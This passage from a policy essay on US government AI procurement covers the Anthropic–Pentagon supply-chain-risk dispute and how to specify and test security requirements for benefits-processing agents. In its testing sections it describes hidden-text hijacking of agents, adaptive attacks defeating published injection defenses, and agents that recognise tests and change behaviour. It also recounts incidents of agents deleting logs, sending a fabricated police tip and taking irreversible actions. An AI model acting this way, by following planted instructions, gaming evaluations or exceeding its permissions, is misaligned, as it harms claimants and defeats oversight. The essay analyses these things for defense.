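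GSA eventually removed most of the neutrality language from its clause. Tillipman welcomed the change, telling FedScoop (*'Hallelujah'*) that it reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". But the order still binds agencies, and vendors must still supply documents about the principles on request. The government also kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means, and worries that officials could use it to exclude views they dislike.

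A security requirement could fail in the same way if it only told vendors to supply "secure" agents. But testers can count how often attacks succeed, for example in making an agent release a payment. They have no comparably simple way to count ideological judgments, because people disagree about what is ideological.

The memorandum will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB acts to keep it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Vendors therefore face the same uncertainty they did with the software attestations.

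### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

In 2026 the government also used its purchasing power to try to change a vendor's limits on military use of its model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov for national security work. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

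That autumn, the two sides began negotiating the use of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

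Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two main reasons for refusing. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wished.

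The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do and that a company should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon it had no objection to that use.

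Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case from outside the government. He argues that commanders can't be sure essential military software will work when they need it if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, also published Mahmood's paper.

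Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would make deadly mistakes, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse a legitimate order. Better testing could reduce either risk, but it couldn't settle who sets the limits on how Claude is used.

### The blacklisting

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

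On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. GSA ended its agreement with Anthropic and suspended Claude on USAi, the service agencies use to try out AI models. The Treasury, the State Department and others also cut ties with the company.

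The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it in 2010 because it worried that adversaries might sabotage the Pentagon's technology. Section 4713 of the general purchasing code is a later law on supply chain risk.

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and that this risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and discussed the dispute in the press. Yet on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

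GSA published its March draft clause within days of the break. The draft would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The licence would have extended the principle at issue in the Pentagon dispute to civilian purchases. GSA dropped the licence from its June draft.

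### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

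Lin also found that section 3252 did not fit the facts. The section concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do either. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. She ruled for the government on one constitutional claim and on claims against several agencies that had taken no final action.

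The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under section 4713. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation during the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September they upheld it two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" changes to Claude's design that would stop it from performing national security work. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic says it trains restrictions into the model.

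The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because it read section 4713 as depending on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

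The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because section 3252 has different wording. But while Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, the majority rejected that claim.

Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider. The company argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases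 since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can buy it at the discount GSA has since negotiated.

### What the dispute means for security requirements

Anthropic told the California court that the government's full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Most of the government's leverage came from forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

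A government that provides one or two per cent of a developer's revenue can therefore apply much more pressure if it also controls what its contractors buy. But Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite that pressure. Lin also held that section 3252 does not let the defence secretary ban unrelated business between contractors and a supplier, so officials can't count on pressure through contractors to enforce a security requirement.

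The dispute may also affect what vendors tell their customers. Buyers depend on developers to tell them where a model is unreliable, because developers know the most about its training and failures. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about such risks. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic was free to warn it about Claude's weaknesses, and that it objected to Anthropic's attempt to turn the warning into a contractual limit. That distinction may not reassure vendors while the courts disagree about why the government acted.

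The government conceded that Michael's concern about hidden changes to a model applies to every developer, so excluding one company can't resolve it. The Pentagon could address it for all developers by testing each model before use and after each change, as it already does with Claude. Since tests can miss backdoors, buyers also have reason to want information about how models are trained.

### What agencies say gets in their way

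More rules won't help an agency that lacks the staff to apply them. In its July 2025 report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, GAO described officials' difficulty complying with existing policies, finding enough technical staff and money, and keeping their own rules up to date. A demanding security test could worsen all three problems if each agency had to design and run it alone.

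In January 2026, GAO recommended that agencies collect and apply the lessons of earlier AI purchases. That would be particularly useful for AI agents. If one office finds that hidden text in a scanned form hijacks a vendor's product, every other office that uses the product needs to know. GSA's clause requires the vendor to notify the contracting officer, but the other offices would still have to be told.

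### Binding rules and advice in other countries

Other governments have written more about agents but made little of it compulsory for vendors. The UK requires central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools that affect the public. These records help outsiders find out where officials use AI, but they don't make agents harder to hijack. The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, covers planted instructions and poisoned training data, but it is voluntary for vendors unless a buyer writes it into a contract.

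The European Union has gone furthest in drafting contract language. In March 2025, experts working with the European Commission published updated model clauses for public buyers of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version addresses both reliability and security, with clauses on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and record-keeping. Buyers set the required levels themselves in annexes to the contract. The clauses have little effect if a buyer copies in general phrases instead of setting a specific limit, such as a maximum attack success rate.

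The model clauses are optional. The EU's AI Act will make comparable duties binding for high-risk systems, including many that decide who receives public benefits, but those duties do not apply yet. Until they do, buyers can use the clauses to demand similar protection.

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires most national agencies to name accountable officials and assess the effects of their AI systems. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also offers model contract clauses on AI, which buyers can adapt. The binding policy therefore mostly governs officials, as M-25-21 does in the US, and the vendor's duties depend on each contract.

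Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, deals most directly with what agents do. It is voluntary, and advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, decide in advance which actions need human approval, and test the agent before and after deployment. Those limits might have kept the welfare office's agent from reaching the supervisor's password.

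The five governments' joint guidance on agents, from spring 2026, is also only advice. It recommends using agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than the purchasing rules of the governments that issued it. M-25-21 allows an American agency to use AI in benefit decisions if it follows the required practices, and GSA's clause doesn't limit agents to low-risk work. An official could therefore comply with every binding US rule without following the central recommendation of the US government's own cyber security agencies.

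Some of this advice would be easy to write into a contract. A buyer can require that the agent have no access to the payment system, and a tester can check that within minutes. Requiring a vendor to supply an agent only for "low-risk" tasks would achieve much less, because the buyer chooses the agent's tasks after the sale.

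## How to write and test a security and reliability requirement

The fifth premise is that officials can write requirements for security and reliability and check whether a product meets them. One way to test this premise is to write them for the welfare office's agent, which reads applications, checks income records, and starts or stops payments. Governments may soon buy agents like this. The Social Security Administration recently asked companies for input on an AI strategy that includes agents, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the head of a security company.

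### Choosing between two agents

Agents A and B, the two bidders in the earlier scoring example, complete 90% and 75% of claims. Now suppose that A also does serious harm in 1% of claims, for instance by stopping a payment that the claimant is entitled to, and B does so in 0.1%. Staff handle whatever the agent leaves unfinished. The net value of giving a claim to an agent is

c × V − h × L

where c is the completion rate, V is the value of a completed claim, h is the harmful-failure rate and L is the loss from a harmful failure.

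If a completed claim saves $50 of staff time and a harmful failure costs L dollars, A is worth 45 − 0.01L dollars per claim and B is worth 37.5 − 0.001L. A saves $7.50 more per claim because it completes more of them, but its additional harm costs 0.009L. These amounts are equal when L is about $833, so B is the better purchase if a harmful failure costs more than that.

| Task | Loss per harmful failure | Net value of A | Net value of B | Better choice |
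|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a file for a clerk | $20 | $44.80 | $37.48 | A |
| Drafting a decision that a clerk checks | $200 | $43.00 | $37.30 | A |
| Stopping a payment | $3,000 | $15.00 | $34.50 | B |
| Changing the bank account that receives payments | $40,000 | −$355.00 | −$2.50 | Neither |

The losses are invented, but they show that one office can have good reason to put capability first for some tasks and security and reliability first for others. The office should leave the last task to its staff, unless they make the same mistake nearly as often as B does.

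The loss from a harmful failure has to include what the claimant loses. If a wrongly stopped payment costs the office $100 in appeals work and the claimant $2,900 in arrears and fees, an office that counts only its own costs will buy A. The loss also has to be an average, which may be far above the typical loss. If nine in ten harmful failures cost $200 and the tenth costs $20,000, the average is $2,180, and B is clearly better, even though A would be better if every failure cost $200.

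### When a minimum requirement beats a scoring weight

Ordinary scoring weights work badly for this choice. Suppose evaluators score harm as 100 minus the percentage of harmful failures, so that A gets 99 points and B gets 99.9. These scores are so close that B wins only if harm makes up more than 94% of the total score. Even a weight of 60% sets the cost of a harmful failure at only $75, or 1.5 times the value of a completed claim. For an agent that stops payments, the correct weight on this scale would be about 98%.

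Evaluators can estimate the dollar cost of each agent's harmful failures and add it to the bid price. This works well when failures are common, small and easy to compensate for, because the buying office can estimate their cost from its own records.

A minimum requirement is better when the office knows that a failure would cost far more than $833 but can't tell how much more. B is the better choice whether a wrongly stopped payment costs $3,000 or $30,000. A minimum is also better against attackers, because the failure rate evaluators measured before the award may not last. Once a fraudster finds hidden text that works, the rate on his claims could jump from 1% to 50%, and the points A earned for completing honest claims would not limit the damage.

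A minimum applied to the wrong task wastes money. If the office excluded A from drafting decisions, it would lose $5.70 per claim, or $570,000 a year on 100,000 claims. It should therefore set a strict minimum for agents that can stop or release payments, then choose among those that pass by price and completed claims. For an agent that only summarises files, it may need no minimum beyond limits on access.

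### What a contract can demand

The office can require specific controls in an agent that handles payments and test each one before paying for the agent. These controls cover much of what the office needs and have little to do with failure rates.

| Demand | Possible wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | The agent can't change bank details or its own permissions | Log in with the agent's credentials and try |
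| Logs | The agent can't alter the record of its actions | Compare it with the payment system's own record |
| Stop control | One official can cut off all the agent's access within a minute | Use it without warning during a busy hour |
| Staged autonomy | The agent only drafts decisions until it has met the error limit | Have clerks check the drafts and count errors |
| Incident notice | The vendor reports hijackings and out-of-scope actions within 72 hours | Run a drill |
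| Retesting | A changed model goes live only after it passes the office's tests | Compare the live version with the tested one |

The first step in limiting access is to give the agent its own identity. If it works through a clerk's account, it can do everything the clerk can, and the log doesn't show which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance also recommends checking permissions at every action, because an attacker can exploit an approval the system granted at start-up and never reviewed.

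The same guidance describes an agent that installs security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The systems an agent acts on should therefore keep their own records. The Mitiga co-founder advises in TechRadar that an agent's account of itself be treated as a claim rather than as evidence. Good records matter more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent may act differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the findings of a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants.

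The workshop also found that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services. A stop control therefore has to revoke the agent's credentials everywhere. Some triggers should be automatic, since participants warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. The requirement should also set rules for restarting the agent. In October, NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling control incidents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend confirming that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanism and permission limits all work before a restart, and suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. They wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, but most would suit a benefits office.

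A deadline for incident notice usually starts when the vendor discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and nobody noticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach. A contract should also require the vendor to review its records at set intervals. It shouldn't copy the official definition of an "SI control incident" unchanged, because that definition excludes hijacking. A vendor could comply without ever reporting that hidden text in a payslip had redirected a payment.

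### Requirements on the model and on the system around it

All the controls in the table except retesting mainly concern the system around the model. An agency's ordinary security staff can check most of them, because they already know how to test whether an account can open a file. Testing requirements on the model itself, such as accuracy and resistance to hijacking, takes many trials and skilled attackers.

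System controls may also hold up better than defences that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds in response to the target's answers. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary program code that examined each answer before the user saw it. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

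Such a check works well for secrets, because a program can search for known secrets. It can also block any payment to an account that isn't on the claimant's file. But it can't detect whether the agent read a monthly payslip as a weekly one, or whether hidden text made the agent report a false income. The office therefore needs system requirements for everything that code can check, and model requirements for the remaining judgements.

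Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal gave officials similar advice at a Washington conference in October. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he said, according to MeriTalk (2026). His company sells security products, but the experiment supports his claim. Agencies may soon have standard wording for the system part, because NIST plans versions of its catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

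Splitting the requirements also lets an integrator guarantee the system part without having to promise that someone else's model will resist a new attack.

### What a clean test proves

If an agent's true harmful-failure rate is p and trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a harmful failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n clean trials, the office can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

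An office that demands 3,000 trials without a harmful failure is asking for an agent much better than its stated limit. Agent B, with a true rate of exactly 0.1%, would pass only 5% of the time, and even an agent ten times better would fail about a quarter of the time. Vendors need to know this before they bid.

If the office only wants to reject agents as bad as A, it can run 475 trials and allow one harmful failure. A would pass 5% of the time and B 92%. This smaller test costs less than a sixth as much, but passing it establishes only that an agent's harmful failure rate is below 1%.

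The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the office's real work. Running 30 payslips 100 times each does not give 3,000 independent trials. If the agent always treats the same payslip in the same way, the office has in effect run only 30 trials, which can show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Random trials also include few rare cases. If one claim in 500 involves a foreign pension, 3,000 random claims will include about six, and six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 40% on such claims. The office should test more of the rare cases where failure would do the most harm.

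Some work doesn't suit automated trials. Automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, according to NIST's draft guidance as described by Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. An automated trial can test whether an agent reads income correctly from a payslip, but experienced caseworkers would have to judge trials in which it decides whether a claimant has a believable explanation for missing records.

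The office can run many of the trials with little extra work by giving the agent autonomy in stages. While the agent only drafts decisions, clerks check each draft anyway, so every claim is a realistic trial that can't stop anyone's payment. But the office can infer little from error-free drafts about how the agent will behave once it can release money, so it needs to restart its count of trials at each stage.

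### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n rule fails against attackers, because they choose the trials. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against hijacking and jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The methods included a competition with over 500 human participants and a program that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved the best ones.

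One defence marks which text the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against these defences with a standard set of fixed attacks, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. An office could have run 3,000 fixed attacks on a slightly better defence, seen none succeed, and concluded that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, even though a determined attacker would have succeeded almost every time.

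Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could fail, rather than how much effort breaking it would take. A buyer needs to know both, so the office can write its requirement in terms of effort. For example, it can require that five skilled testers who know the design, working for two weeks with automated tools, fail to make the agent release a payment. Laboratories rate safes similarly, by how long an expert with tools takes to open them. Such a test indicates how much a fraudster would have to spend, which the office can compare with how much he could steal, though it doesn't give the probability of a successful attack.

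A test in which no attack succeeds is stronger evidence of security when the testers adapt their attacks as they go. The 15,000 attacks on the program-code filter are much better evidence than 15,000 attacks from a fixed list would be, although they don't prove a failure rate below 0.02%, because each attempt built on earlier ones.

### Tests that vendors prepare for and agents recognise

Vendors will train their models on any test they can get. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on attacks that beat earlier versions may still fail against new attacks, even in the same scenario.

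The usual remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme that runs developers' models on data they can't see, in a closed environment. There is no evidence yet of how well it works for agents. Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks are for models that interpret images, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Testers should also limit how many versions a vendor can submit, because the vendor learns something from every score.

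Secrecy doesn't help if the agent recognises that it is in a test. The five governments warn in their guidance that agents may change their behaviour to do well in evaluations. They recommend varying the conditions, such as the timing of the test and whether other agents are present. An office could also mix invented claims into the live queue, some with planted instructions, and direct any resulting payments to an account it controls. In their October practices, NIST and its partners recommend "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. A fake password for a supervisor's account, left in a shared folder, would work well because an agent that stays within its limits has no reason to use it.

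These measures make sense, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how much they help. GPT-6 Astra spotted signs of a simulation in AISI's tests, and a capable agent might recognise an invented claimant too. Limits on access are less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent without permission to change bank details can't change them, whether or not it believes it is being tested.

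### Tests that expire

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a month and wants 3,000 clean drafts before it lets the agent enter decisions. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the count restarts each time and the agent never moves beyond drafting.

The office first needs to know about the change. GSA's clause requires 30 days' notice, and the June draft would also have required vendors to give notice within seven days if a change weakened safety features or made the model perform worse, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). A buyer could write the seven-day requirement into its own contract.

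The office can then match the retest to the change. After a small update, it might rerun the 475 trials and all the attacks that worked before, which a computer can do overnight if the answers are easy to check. After a change of model, it would bring back the human attackers, because resisting old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. Old attacks can still help distinguish between models, as the replays after Gray Swan's competition showed. Tests of access limits stay useful longest, because a new model doesn't change what the payment system allows.

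The contract should also let the office keep the old version until the new one passes. This can be risky, because the old version may have a weakness that the update fixes. If attackers are already exploiting that weakness, the office may do better to suspend the agent's access to payments until the retest is finished.

### Small firms and missing testers

A full test costs about the same for a small vendor as for a large one. A $300,000 test would be 0.6% of a $50 million contract and 30% of a $1 million contract. Duties that also apply to a vendor's suppliers add to the burden on small vendors. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted that GSA's June proposal would have reached companies that may not be party to the main contract. A ten-person integrator would have had to persuade a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars to accept the proposal's terms.

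The best remedy is probably for governments to pay for the test, or run it themselves, and let every agency use the result. Agencies often reuse FedRAMP's cloud authorisations, which is some evidence that this works. The Department of Energy has built a shared facility, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities and vendors can upload models, attack them and compare the results on equal terms, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Unless developers cooperate, the facility will be most useful for openly available models, because a buyer can hardly upload a model that its developer keeps secret. The office can also help small firms by requiring less testing when less is at stake, since an agent that only summarises files, for example, doesn't need 3,000 clean trials.

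Few agencies employ people who can test an AI agent by attacking it. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* reports that purchasing and technology staff typically work separately, so the people who write the contract may not know what a tester could check.

CAISI agreed in March to help GSA choose benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, and the two plan to write checklists that other agencies can adopt. GSA did not tell FedScoop what the evaluations would measure or whether it would publish the results. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own AI tests. These plans are sensible, but it is too early to know whether they will lead to better purchases.

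Central testers will also have to be selective. CAISI's work concentrates on national security, and it had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The Open Contracting Partnership counted 521 public AI contracts awarded by the UK alone in 2025. A team with CAISI's output could test the few models behind most of those contracts, but not 521 finished systems. That is another reason to test models centrally and leave each agency to check access, logs and stop controls itself.

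### Whether a person must approve every action

Officials disagree about how much of an agent's work people should review. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, but with narrow privileges and under continuous monitoring. In MeriTalk's account, neither official offered figures.

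The two-agent example shows what figures they would need. Suppose a clerk's check costs $6 per claim and catches 80% of harmful failures, and the agent can stop payments, so that each harmful failure costs $3,000. Review raises A's net value from $15 to $33 per claim, so Phogat would be right about A. Rojas would be right about B, because review prevents only $2.40 of expected loss per claim and lowers B's net value from $34.50 to $30.90. Review is worthwhile when it costs less per claim than the harmful-failure rate times the share of those failures it catches times the loss from each one.

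The 80% catch rate may be optimistic. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably before, according to Computer Weekly. If clerks who have seen hundreds of good drafts catch only 40% of A's harmful failures, A's net value with review falls to $21. A more reliable agent may get worse supervision because its rare mistakes give clerks little practice in finding them.

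Singapore takes a middle position and recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). In its July advice to organisations, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly asks for approval of high-impact or sensitive actions. Approval has to come before the action because a review the next morning may find a mistake that can't be undone. In August, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't reverse the removal (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, 2026).

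The commentary in Route Fifty would require a person to approve every action that involves benefits eligibility. At ten minutes each, 1,000 claims a day would occupy about 21 clerks. If clerks reviewed only decisions to refuse a claim or stop a payment, and these made up a tenth of the total, the office would need about two. They would also have to review unusually large payments and changes of bank details, because a fraudster who hijacks the agent wants a claim approved. A second agent, preferably built on another developer's model, could check the remaining claims, though some hidden text works on several models and could fool both agents.

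The office can test the clerks who review drafts as well as its agent. It can slip drafts with known errors into their work, count how many they catch, and correct any they miss before anyone is affected. If the clerks catch only 40%, the office can give them fewer drafts and more time for each, or take away the agent's power to stop payments.

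## The case for putting capability first

A minimum requirement for security and reliability can leave an office with an agent that completes fewer claims, and funding security research means less money for other projects. The sixth premise is that the gain is worth this loss. Senior US officials have argued that speed matters more, most openly in defence.

### Speed as official policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument in a January 2026 AI strategy for what is now the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He wanted the military to have vendors' latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The only other primary criterion he named was a model's "objectivity". A Barrier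 Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and his list of likely barriers includes testing, certification and the security approvals that systems need before they go live.

In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is for the military and intelligence agencies. He wants the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC considers the memorandum's commitment to civil liberties lip service.

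But Trump also ordered the agencies to "prioritize the R&D of technologies that enable AI reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability". He gave officials 120 days to draft baseline security practices and standard test methods. He also offered companies help with security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", and so conceded much of the second premise. The memorandum therefore favours speed in purchasing and reliability in research. A government could reasonably choose that combination, but the memorandum sets no budget for the research.

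Hegseth's 30-day deadline leaves enough time for a hijacking test if the testers are ready. Developers could save more time by giving testers access before release, as OpenAI did when AISI examined GPT-6 Astra. But the deadline leaves almost no time to fix an agent that fails. Congress ordered the Pentagon by statute to set AI security standards, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive that order, but it may be able to waive particular tests officials write to carry it out.

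### Rivals who will not wait

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that briefly led a popular coding leaderboard. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the US could not afford to slow AI development through excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On this reasoning, if the US slows down and China doesn't, the world gets the same risky agents slightly later, and China controls the best of them. A country with slower agents could also lose a war, and few hijackings would do as much harm.

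How cautious the US can be depends partly on the size of its lead over China. CAISI (2026) and Epoch AI estimate the gap across many kinds of task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking skills. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of test scores, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate from late November.

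| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best downloadable and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | Hacking skills of downloadable and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
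| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times, October 2026 | Scores on the LiveBench test | 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months |

CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's skill and each question's difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would correctly answer about 93% of questions that DeepSeek's model gets right half the time. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model is only two months behind. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one.

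Bloomberg's 3% is a small difference in scores on one test, and it can't be converted into a lead in months. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lead of roughly four to nine months fits most of the estimates.

A security requirement's effect on that lead depends on whether it delays the use of each model or slows the development of all of them. If the American lead is seven months and an agency spends a month testing every new model, it would still be using models six months ahead of China's best. But if a policy slowed American development by 10% while China kept its pace, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in just under six years.

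Purchasing rules mostly cause the first kind of delay. Governments provide perhaps one or two per cent of a leading developer's revenue, so requiring a benefits office's agent to pass a hijacking test will hardly slow the training of the next model. The argument about China is much stronger against limits on training than against purchasing rules.

Even there, its supporters rarely specify how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. The argument could still hold, because each additional month of lead could be worth something even if no particular number were enough. But its supporters need to estimate what a month is worth and compare it with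 the harm from insecure agents. Hegseth asserts in his strategy that the lead matters more, but he doesn't make that comparison.

Some security work also protects the lead. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "distillation", training one model on another's output. Anthropic has since strengthened its defences, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. These defences don't help a benefits office, because a model that is hard to copy can still be easy to hijack. But hijacking does affect an army's lead, because an enemy who can plant text in what an agent reads may be able to turn a superior agent against its owner.

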